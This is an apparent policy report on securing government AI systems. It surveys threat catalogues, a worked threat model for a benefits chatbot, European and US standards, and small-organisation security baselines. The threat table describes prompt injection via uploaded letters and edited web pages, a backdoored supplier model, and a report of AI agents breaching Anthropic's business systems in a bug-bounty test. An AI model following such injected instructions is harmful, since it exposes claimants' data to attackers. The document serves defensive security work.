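Security teams rarely read papers like these and instead work from catalogues. The largest for AI is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. ATLAS is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as getting access or stealing data, and the entries underneath are techniques for achieving it.

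MITRE ATLAS is growing fast. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, 112 in total (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). By the May 2026 release it had about 170 under 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, and EC-Council, a security training company, counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The current number of techniques is probably higher, because MITRE now publishes updates every month (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). For comparison, ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for office and cloud systems in October 2026 (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

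ATLAS has grown partly because people are documenting more, and an entry doesn't mean that criminals use the technique. Each technique now has a maturity level. The lowest, "feasible", means only that the technique has worked in research. Analysts can filter by level, which helps a small team put the speculative entries last.

The NIST taxonomy is shorter, with about two dozen numbered attack types. Its most useful feature for an analyst is that it sorts attacks by what the attacker must control: the training data, the model, the documents the system reads, or only the ability to send questions. If nobody outside the department can alter a system's documents, the analyst can set aside indirect prompt injection by outsiders.

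OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the shortest lists. Its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models starts with prompt injection, and it has a separate top ten for AI agents. Developers who don't consult ATLAS may well read a list this short, although it can't cover every risk.

An analyst checks a list against the system diagram, strikes out what doesn't apply, and turns the rest into specific threats. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, recommends ATLAS for this because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a formality. Cunningham and Dotter also describe ready-made scripts for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. However, a longer list does not guarantee a complete threat model. The students in the STRIDE study had a catalogue and still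 missed most of the applicable threats.

### Getting from threats to controls

An agency that has identified a threat still has to choose controls for it. American agencies choose them from NIST's general catalogue, which predates most of these attacks. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), matches threats to NIST controls. It splits a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model and the data. For each threat, a table gives the relevant controls for each element, the risk that will probably remain, and the number of the related ATLAS technique.

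Their entry on disclosure of sensitive information, for example, covers prompts that get a model to leak data from connected sources. Two controls appear under all four elements: restricting where information may flow, and "least privilege", which gives each user and program only the access it needs. They also warn that it is hard to find every path by which an AI system might leak data, so the agency will need continuous monitoring as well.

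Kressel and colleagues mark 100 of NIST's controls as potentially affected by AI and supply questions for assessors to ask about them. The framework adds to three steps of the Risk Management Framework (prepare, select and assess) and leaves the others largely unchanged, so agencies can keep their existing procedure. For rented AI services, the supplier usually carries out part of a control and the agency does the rest, and someone has to record who does which part.

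The table's entry on model poisoning lists a single control, on supply chains, but the text beside it also recommends restricting access and testing continually. An assessor who copied only the control numbers would miss most of the advice.

### A threat model of the benefits chatbot

The Department of Benefits can now do for its chatbot what it did for its web form. Its team starts with the diagram, which in words looks like this:

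- **External entities:** visitors, the national identity service, and the council and department websites.
- **Processes:** the chat application, the nightly indexing job, the claim look-up tool, and the supplier's model.
- **Data stores:** the search index, the claims register, and the conversation log.
- **Flows:** data follows the two routes set out earlier, one for general questions and one for claims. Council pages, uploaded letters and claim details can all end up in the model's prompt, and the model's requests reach the register through the look-up tool.

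The team marks four trust boundaries. The first separates the public from the application. The second separates the websites from the index, because councils write some of the pages. The third separates the department from the supplier, with prompts going out and answers coming back. The fourth surrounds the claims register in the government data centre.

A fifth boundary should separate the department's instructions from all other text in the prompt, but the team has no reliable way to enforce it. Their working rule is instead to trust the model's output no more than the least trustworthy text in the prompt. If the prompt contains a stranger's letter, the application treats any request from the model as though the stranger had made it.

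The likely attackers are those who can control or influence some part of the system. Anyone can send the chatbot questions, including fraudsters, vandals and a claimant's violent former partner. Council staff, or a criminal who steals a council password, can change documents that the chatbot reads. Anyone who publishes on the web might influence the supplier's training data. The supplier controls the model, and the contractor's engineers have access to the look-up tool's service account, which can read any claim.

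From the diagram, STRIDE and the AI lists, the team arrives at eight threats.

| Threat | Property lost | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed-in claimant talks the model into requesting a stranger's claim | Confidentiality | The look-up tool takes the claimant's identity from the sign-in, never from the model, and refuses every other claim | Testers bypass the model and send the tool 1,000 requests for other people's claims. It must refuse them all |
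| Someone edits a council page so that the chatbot directs visitors to a fake sign-in site | Integrity | Staff review changed council pages before indexing, and the application removes links to unapproved sites | Testers put a harmless instruction and an unapproved link in a trial page and check that the link never reaches the screen |
| A letter that a claimant uploads contains hidden instructions to send her claim details elsewhere | Confidentiality | The application blocks claim look-ups in any conversation with an attachment, and never loads outside content | Testers upload trial letters and watch for look-ups and for connections to outside addresses |
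| The supplier's model has a backdoor | Integrity | The department approves each model version before use, and gives the model no credentials of its own | Testers replace the model with a program that always makes the most harmful request, and check that the other controls hold |
| The supplier trains a later model on the department's prompts, and that model repeats claim details | Confidentiality | The contract forbids such training, and the application removes names and account numbers before sending a prompt | Testers send invented claims with unique details and try to extract them from later models |
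| A contractor's engineer reads a neighbour's claim through the shared service account, then denies it | Confidentiality and accountability | The register records the person behind every read, and engineers use accounts in their own names | Auditors pick 50 reads at random and trace each one to a person |
| Vandals send a flood of long questions | Availability | The application limits the length and number of questions, and a plain page with the helpline number takes over if it fails | Testers send ten times the normal traffic to a trial copy |
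| A thief gets past the national identity check and signs in as a claimant | Confidentiality | The chat hides most of each account number, and the department alerts the claimant to sign-ins from new devices | Testers sign in to a trial account from a new device, check what the chat reveals and wait for the alert |

An analyst using STRIDE alone would probably miss the letter. Suppose a scammer posing as a charity sends it to a claimant, who uploads it to ask what it means. The claimant is who she says she is, the file arrives unaltered, and the connection is encrypted, so an analyst who checks that flow for tampering, disclosure and denial of service will find nothing wrong. To recognise the danger, the analyst has to know that a model may follow instructions in a document, which every AI threat list includes under prompt injection.

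An analyst using only a list of AI attacks would miss the engineer's denial. No model is involved, and the NIST taxonomy by design leaves ordinary attacks on the surrounding software to other catalogues. ATLAS includes the misuse of valid accounts, so it might lead an analyst to the snooping. But the department also can't prove from the register's log who looked, because the log records only the name of the service account. STRIDE covers this problem in its repudiation category.

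Two of the tests leave out the model because ordinary software gives more reliable evidence than a model whose answers vary. Replacing the model with a hostile program also means the team does not have to guess what triggers a backdoor.

Other tests are weaker. If a later model doesn't repeat the invented claims, the supplier may have kept its promise, or the model may have trained on the claims without memorising them. Some controls also make the service worse. If look-ups are blocked when there is an attachment, a claimant with a confusing letter about her claim can't ask about both the letter and the claim in one conversation. The department may decide that the control isn't worth this inconvenience, but it will need to score the threats before it can settle such questions.

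The table covers only the chatbot's current design. Once the look-up tool can also write to the register, as the department plans, an instruction hidden in a letter could redirect a pension as well as reveal its details. The team will have to work through the whole diagram again before anyone grants the tool write access.

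## From joint guidance to a European standard, 2023 to 2026

The Department of Benefits drew up its threat model on its own initiative. Another department with a similar chatbot might do less, or nothing. Between 2023 and 2026, governments and standards bodies tried to set minimum security requirements for everyone. Britain and its partners wrote new requirements specifically for AI, which became a European Standard, while NIST began adapting the frameworks and controls that American agencies already use. The European Union wrote a cybersecurity duty for some AI systems into law and then postponed it.

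### From advice to a standard

The European Standard grew out of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of November 2023, as Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for the UK technology department, recounts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidelines with CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, and 19 international partners endorsed them. They divide the life of an AI system into four stages:

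- **Secure design:** staff learn about the threats, model them, and weigh security when they choose a model.
- **Secure development:** developers check their suppliers, keep track of their assets, and document data, models and prompts.
- **Secure deployment:** the organisation protects the infrastructure and the model, and prepares for incidents before release.
- **Secure operation and maintenance:** the organisation watches the system's behaviour and inputs, manages updates, and shares what it learns.

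In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The agencies came from the same five countries that issued the 2026 warning about AI-assisted attackers. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, as most government departments do.

Both documents are advice. A department could follow the parts it liked, and a buyer who wrote "follow the guidelines" into a contract would have struggled to prove that a supplier hadn't followed them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turned the advice into numbered provisions that an auditor can check. It also added a fifth stage, secure end of life, which covers disposing of models and data.

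ETSI, one of three bodies that the EU recognises as writers of European standards, then took over the text. In April 2025 it issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). To turn this into a full European Standard, ETSI had to put a draft to public enquiry and a vote through the national standards bodies. More than 30 countries were involved, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The Slovenian edition of the resulting standard, EN 304 223, is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Irish guidelines for public bodies already build on it.

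### Thirteen principles, and who has to follow them

The Code and the standard have the same 13 principles, with almost identical headings. Both assign each principle to particular actors. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy a model or system in their own organisation, or for a client under contract. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data a system uses.

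In the benefits chatbot, the model supplier is a developer and the department is an operator. The department is arguably a developer too, because it and its contractor built a system around the supplier's model. The department is also the data custodian for the claims register, and the councils are custodians of their own web pages, though they may not realise it. A company that only resells access to a model probably falls outside the Code, so a department that buys through a reseller needs commitments from the model's developer.

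| Principle | Mainly applies to | One of its requirements in the UK Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | All three | Security training covers AI and fits each person's role |
| 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | The system gets only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | Developers tell operators about threats they cannot resolve |
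| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | If human oversight is a control, technical measures make it workable |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | All three | Operators adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | They write and test plans for AI incidents and recovery |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | All three | Operators justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model |
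| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | They record where public training data came from |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | Operators test before deployment, with developers' support |
| 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Mostly operators | Users learn how the system uses and stores their data |
| 11. Maintain updates | Developers, operators | Developers issue security updates where possible |
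| 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | Operators log what the system and its users do |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | They securely delete data when they retire a system |

The eighth principle addresses a problem that Carlini and colleagues exposed when they bought lapsed web domains. The Code recommends that developers record at least the address of each page they collect and the date and time they collected it. If someone later reports that a site was serving poisoned pictures in March, developers with these records can check whether they downloaded any.

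Each provision in the Code uses either "shall", which "indicates a requirement for the voluntary Code", or "should", which "indicates a recommendation". An organisation that says it follows the Code has to meet every "shall" that applies to it, but may depart from a "should".

Some principles only recommend an important step instead of requiring it. The twelfth says that operators *shall* log system and user actions, but only that they *should* analyse the logs. GAO, the US government's audit office, had already found agencies failing to analyse the logs of their cloud systems.

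### Three provisions in detail

**Threat modelling.** Developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". Under the next sentence, which is only a recommendation, threat modelling *should* include regular reviews and *should* address attacks on AI such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. On a strict reading, a department could meet the requirement with the STRIDE analysis it did for its old web form, even though that analysis would have missed the instructions hidden in a claimant's letter.

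Other parts are firmer. The organisation has to repeat the analysis whenever somebody introduces or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. If the benefits department gives its look-up tool permission to change records, it has to redo its threat model. Developers also have to manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as image and audio input in a service that handles only text.

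The most demanding part of the Code requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models. Operators must then tell users. Since developers have only partial defences against prompt injection, a department that follows the Code would have to warn visitors that a document they upload might manipulate the chatbot's answer. That seems right in principle, but users may soon stop reading a warning that appears before every conversation.

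**Asset inventory.** All three actors have to keep "a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets connect. The department's inventory would list the model and its version, the standing instructions, the search index, the conversation logs, the look-up tool and its service account. Recording the connections would show that text from a council's website reaches the same prompt as a claimant's payment details, which a list alone would not show.

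The organisation also has to control versions, and the Code recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For the chatbot, that could mean keeping copies of the search index made before a bad council page entered it. One provision requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers how they manage prompts, while another only recommends a log of changes to the standing instructions. An auditor would have to decide which to apply.

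None of this is exotic, but British reviewers had found asset management weak even in critical government systems without AI.

**Testing before release.** Developers must ensure that every model or system they release has been security tested. Operators must then test it again before deployment, with the developers' support, and both must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The operator's test is worthwhile because the supplier tests a general-purpose model, and only the department can test whether that model will expose another person's claim when connected to the department's own look-up tool.

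The Code recommends, but does not require, several measures that would make this testing more convincing: using independent testers with the right skills, passing the developer's findings to the operator, and treating a major update as a new model that needs fresh tests. It also recommends that developers let operators preview changes and choose between versions. The benefits department relies on having that choice, because it plans to approve each model version before use and can't do so if its supplier replaces the old one overnight.

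The testing provisions set no pass mark. A department whose chatbot exposes a stranger's claim in three out of 1,000 trials has met the requirement by testing it. Somebody still has to decide whether three failures are acceptable. Two companion ETSI documents may help. One is a guide with worked cases, including a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments. The other covers how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard.

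### Adapting what agencies already have

NIST starts from frameworks that organisations were using before AI, including its own Cybersecurity Framework. This is a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations to achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), by Megas and colleagues, keeps this list. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the profile applies three areas of AI work, which NIST calls Secure, Defend and Thwart, to the existing outcomes and suggests what to consider in each.

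A department reviewing how it detects attacks, for instance, would consider signs of tampering with its chatbot (Secure), AI tools that help its analysts sift alerts (Defend), and phishing messages that AI has made harder to recognise (Thwart). The Code covers only the first. The third is relevant even to a department that uses no AI.

The other project is more detailed. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists the five kinds of use for which NIST is planning control overlays to its general catalogue, SP 800-53:

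1. adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
3. using a single AI agent;
4. using several agents together;
5. developing AI systems.

An overlay adds guidance to an existing control. For example, if a control requires an agency to list the components of a system, an assessor who knows ordinary software would accept a list of servers and programs. An overlay for language models could specify that the list must also include the model version and the standing instructions. The agency would still use the same control, form and assessor.

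Neither project has produced a finished document. NIST published the preliminary draft of the Profile on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May, and its project page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". For the overlays, the project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline, for predictive AI only, from January 2026. The benefits chatbot's department would still be waiting for the overlay for generative assistants, and perhaps the one for single agents.

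The names have changed faster than the contents. Like the Profile's web page, the overlays now use the term SI. On 20 October their name changed from COSAiS ("Securing AI Systems") to COSIS ("Super Intelligence Systems"). Documents already published keep their old titles, so anyone searching for them has to try both names.

### The case for each approach

The best argument for a new standard is that EN 304 223 states duties that people would otherwise have to infer from a general catalogue of controls. An experienced assessor might deduce from a supply-chain control that a model developer should record the source of its training data, but a less experienced one, or a supplier with a deadline, might not. The standard also divides the work among developers, operators and data custodians. This matters because a government chatbot typically involves several organisations, and each can assume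 that another has dealt with a problem. Hall adds that buyers can cite a common baseline in contracts and that suppliers will be able to assemble audit evidence more easily. The standard is also available to foreign suppliers, who have no reason to know a ministry's internal rulebook.

Supporters of overlays can point out that ordinary security measures provide most of an AI system's protection. The benefits department's staff already knew nearly all the controls in its threat table from older systems: access rules, logs, limits on traffic, contract terms and alerts about new devices. American agencies already have a catalogue of such controls, assessors trained to check them, and officials who sign off on systems based on the results. They can also inherit controls from shared systems. A separate AI standard would add a second set of paperwork to a process that practitioners already find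 slow, and two assessors might examine the same password rule under different headings. The UK government accepts part of this argument, since it presents its Code as an addendum to a more general code for software.

The overlays don't exist, which weakens the argument for them. A department that wants to release a chatbot this winter can use EN 304 223 now, whereas an American agency has to adapt the catalogue itself, perhaps using Kressel and colleagues' tables, which match AI threats to NIST controls. But the standard's provisions aren't necessarily the right ones just because it came first. The Code predates the agent incidents of 2026, and its requirement to limit a system's permissions is sound but brief for a system that can act on official records.

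The two approaches will probably end up with similar content. ETSI has already mapped its requirements to NIST's draft Profile and to Singapore's guidelines, so a supplier should be able to reuse some evidence, although NIST may change the draft. The approaches differ more in whom they can reach. Overlays suit an agency's own systems, where it has assessors and an authorising official, while a standard suits the companies it buys from. A government that rents its models will probably want to put the standard in the contract and apply its existing controls, adapted for AI, to its own systems.

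### What is binding

The UK Code is voluntary, and a European Standard is not a law. The 2026 deadlines for EN 304 223 applied to the national standards bodies, which had to publish it. Companies in those countries don't have to follow it unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them to. NIST's Profile is also guidance. However, the Risk Management Framework is mandatory for US federal agencies, so an overlay used within it could become binding in practice, because assessors check the controls that an agency writes into a system's security plan.

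Contracts are currently the strongest tool governments have. A ministry can make every "shall" provision in the standard a condition of purchase, and can also require the recommendations it cares about, such as independent testing.

The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed its plan for a code and a global standard, and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure approval among people who chose to respond. They don't show how many organisations later followed such guidance voluntarily, for example by writing an inventory or hiring a tester. Endorsing a code is much easier than following it, and the weak basic controls that independent reviewers found in British departments are a reason not to assume that endorsement leads to adoption.

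Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph requires them to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical solutions must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

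The duty covers only high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. The benefits chatbot probably isn't covered, because it explains the rules and reports on claims but doesn't decide them. If the department later let it assess claims, Article 15 would apply, and the department might be responsible as the "provider". The Act uses that word for anyone, including a public authority, who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name, even if they bought the model from somebody else.

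*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Some difficulties are visible in the text itself. It does not quantify "appropriate", and the paragraph requiring the Commission to encourage ways of measuring performance mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. Lawyers could also argue about whether a signed-in claimant who manipulates a model into revealing a stranger's record is an "unauthorised third party", since she is entitled to use the service. A different paragraph, on errors and faults, covers an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

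Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement authorities. High-risk systems already in service when the duty begins are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits-assessment system launched in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 15.

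The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider complies with a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the corresponding part of the law unless they can show otherwise. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the cybersecurity standard. EN 304 223 is a separate standard from ETSI. ETSI describes it as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but the Estonian standards body's entry for it lists "None" under directives or regulations. Meeting EN 304 223 gives a supplier useful evidence, but not the legal presumption that its system complies.

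EN 18286, on quality management, is the one AI standard that CEN and CENELEC have taken through to harmonised status. It supports Article 17 of the Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained that status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity standard was much less advanced at that time. The draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), dates from May 2026, and the German public enquiry on it ran until 15 July, according to the entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft carries a warning that it isn't yet a European Standard and may change.

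It is more specific than the Code. For each of the five problems in Article 15, it has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. It adds a section on threats to generative AI and defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Article doesn't mention by name. It also has a section on acceptance criteria for tests. If the final version contains usable criteria, an assessor would have some basis for judging those three failures in a thousand.

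Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the draft lets providers use another measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible because many published defences have failed, but it means that two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same system. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so the case of the contractor's engineer who reads a neighbour's claim through a shared account would fall under the older security standards.

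## What start-ups and university laboratories are asked to do, 2025 to 2026

The Department of Benefits rents its chatbot's model from a large company with its own security staff. Suppose the department also wants a tool that sorts claimants' letters by subject, and a five-person university laboratory offers to build it. The laboratory will hold thousands of real letters, train its model at a national computing facility, and give the department software for official use. Someone who wants to steal the letters or tamper with the model can attack the laboratory instead of the department.

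Large organisations usually set money aside for security, while small firms often go unprotected. Such, Ciholas and colleagues point out that this also endangers the data of the small firms' customers and partners. Customers don't necessarily check whether the firms they buy from are protected, and Computer Weekly reports that only 28% of British businesses had formally assessed their suppliers in the previous 12 months.

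Laboratories also work differently from the companies for which most security rules are written. Security is often nobody's main job. Researchers share code and data with co-authors at other universities so that others can check and extend their work. Many groups use the same computing cluster, and students come and go every year, sometimes leaving active accounts behind. A start-up has fewer visitors, but it may run almost entirely on rented software, and its founders may have administrator rights to everything. If rules ignore these habits, for example by banning outside collaborators, people will probably move the work to personal laptops.

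### The research exclusion

According to the scope statement in SIST's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), EN 304 223, the European Standard for AI security, is not designed for academics who create and test AI systems "only for research purposes", meaning systems that are "not going to be deployed". Estonia's edition, which took effect on 31 December 2025, has the same exclusion. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) directs readers to a free copy, so a small laboratory need not pay to read the standard.

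The exclusion is reasonable for a doctoral student who trains a model, writes a paper about it and deletes it. It doesn't apply to a start-up that sells a product, and on a plain reading it stops covering a university model once somebody plans to deploy it. The exclusion never covered the letter-sorting tool, because the department intends to use it.

Harder cases arise when plans change. A laboratory might train a model for a paper in 2025 and hear from an interested ministry in 2026. It can then add access rules and run security tests, but it can't easily trace the source of each training document if nobody recorded it. Publishing a model's weights also creates a hard case, because anyone who downloads the model can deploy it, even if the researchers never intended to. A laboratory that thinks an agency might someday use its work would be wise to keep records from the start, even if the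 standard doesn't require it.

The exclusion also applies only to this standard. A laboratory that holds patients' records still has to follow data protection law and its agreement with the hospital, even if it never shares its model outside the laboratory.

### Advice, grants and contracts

Britain's National Protective Security Authority and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offer small organisations two sets of voluntary guidance. *Secure Innovation* advises founders of technology start-ups to make someone at board level responsible for security, work out which assets matter most, and look into investors and partners before sharing anything valuable. *Trusted Research*, for universities, deals mainly with international collaboration and covers who the partner is, who else might benefit from the work, and what the contract protects.

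Funders can make this kind of advice a condition of funding. Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, in force since 2024, bars federal research grants for work that advances listed technologies, including AI, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with, or supported by, certain foreign institutions connected to military or state security bodies. The policy screens researchers' affiliations but doesn't check a laboratory's computer security, such as whether its servers still use the manufacturer's default password.

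National computing facilities can set conditions for using their machines, such as a separate login for each person and a duty to report stolen credentials. These conditions bind even students who will never read a European standard. But they protect the facility more than the laboratory's data, because the facility can't monitor what researchers copy to their own laptops.

Some public contracts already contain security terms. Since 2014 the UK government has required some central government suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, including those that handle personal information or provide certain computing services. The US Defense Department puts cybersecurity requirements into contracts with suppliers that receive protected defence information. A university that signs such a contract takes on the same duties as a company, even if the professor who sought the funding has not read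 the security terms.

### Evidence for a small baseline

Cyber Essentials requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration (changing default passwords and switching off unneeded services), user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. At the basic level an organisation assesses itself, a board member signs the answers, and a certification body reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical testing. Certificates last one year.

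The scheme is deliberately limited to five controls. Its designers assumed an attacker who comes in over the internet using publicly known tools. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, people suggested many more controls, but each would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow. The controls aren't meant to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and they don't address prompt injection or poisoned training data.

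The most quoted evidence on Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification.

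These comparisons have a selection effect, because organisations that get certified may already be more careful than those that don't. In a hypothetical example, one in 100 careful firms makes a claim each year and ten in 100 careless firms do, whether or not they have a certificate. If 90% of certified firms and 10% of uncertified firms are careful, certified firms will make 1.9 claims per 100 firms and uncertified firms will make 9.1. That is 79% fewer claims for certified firms, even though the certificate has no effect.

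Real firms probably don't divide that neatly, so the controls may well have helped. In the survey for DSIT, 35% of certificate holders said they first got one mainly because government contracts required it, and some of these firms presumably weren't especially keen on security. But firms that bid for government contracts may also differ from other firms in other ways, and claims data alone can't separate these effects.

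The evaluators surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. They mostly asked for opinions rather than measuring how often attacks succeeded, because attacks can be rare and victims may keep quiet about them. Among holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident that they could keep taking steps to reduce risk. However, organisations without a certificate reported similarly high understanding and confidence, which DSIT says is probably due to overconfidence. Holders also thought they would probably have adopted the controls anyway, in which case the scheme added less than its supporters think.

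Of 53 surveyed organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The group is small, but the result suggests that following the larger standard doesn't guarantee that an organisation has basic controls in place.

Two kinds of technical study assess the Cyber Essentials controls without asking people how safe they feel. In 2015, Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University checked the controls against 200 published software vulnerabilities. Citing this work, DSIT reports that the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the controls completely mitigated 131 of the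 200, or about 66%. The 99% figure probably includes partial mitigation, so the 66% figure is safer to use when claiming that the controls stop attacks.

Badva and colleagues then studied actual breaches. A security company gave them 50 incident reports, of which 45 had enough detail to use. For each of those 45, they drew a tree of the events that led to the harm and marked the points where a control could have blocked the attacker. In one ransomware case, the intruders got in through either a flaw in a Windows tool or a malicious email; it is unclear from the incident report which. Updates, malware protection or safer settings might have stopped them at that point. Once inside, they created new accounts and turned off the antivirus program, which stricter access control could have prevented.

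Across the 45 cases, the five controls could have dealt with most attacks at the first stage. Once an attacker was inside, organisations often needed more, especially back-ups, logging and monitoring, and staff who recognise a suspicious message. The researchers made these judgements after the attacks, and a control they judged effective might have failed in a busy office. The reports also came from a single company's clients. A small laboratory could still reasonably use the study to order its work, putting the five controls first and back-ups and logs soon after.

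St. James's Place, a British wealth management firm, made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory across its network of partner firms, and NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. Self-selection is less of a concern here because the partners didn't choose to take part. But this is a before-and-after comparison at one firm, with no control group, and the firm may have made other improvements at the same time.

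Overall, the evidence that the five controls prevent many ordinary attacks is decent, but it doesn't establish that they prevent 80% or 92% of them.

### Why some standards stick

Few of the smallest firms have adopted even this baseline. In the year to June 2026, certification bodies issued 46,245 certificates, up 19.6% on the year before. CyberSmart (2026), a company that sells certification services, calculates from government figures that about 52% of large UK employers hold a certificate, compared with 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of micro firms (fewer than ten staff, the size band of the five-person laboratory).

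In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, examined why some security standards change behaviour and others don't. They started with seven American compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and card payments, and also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They focus on the developers of the most advanced models, but extend their recommendations to models used in government decisions. They found four elements that every regime needs, and cases where a weakness in one of them caused trouble.

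| Element | What it involves | What went wrong where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A body with enough authority, money and expertise | The office enforcing US health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches rose |
| Security requirements | Clear and current rules | The government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant |
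| Verification | Audits, tests or reports that reveal the truth | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so card-payment firms with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or benefits that a firm can lose | Some electricity companies didn't fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress allowed penalties in 2005 |

Slow administration causes its own problems. When FedRAMP couldn't keep up with applications from cloud companies, some agencies used services it hadn't approved.

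Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated firms perform. Their four elements therefore explain compliance better than safety. On these four elements, Cyber Essentials has clear leadership, short rules that its managers review every year, and a real incentive, which is access to contracts. It is weakest on verification, since only about a third of certified organisations also hold the independently tested Plus certificate.

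### How Cathedral got into Anthropic

A laboratory that secures its own machines can still be exposed through software it rents. This happened in October 2026 to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has far more security staff than any start-up in a ministry's supply chain.

Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to try to break into Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outsiders test them and report flaws. It said the agents got in within 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that they entered through ordinary business software from other companies, not through Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models.

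Anthropic confirmed the access but said it covered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

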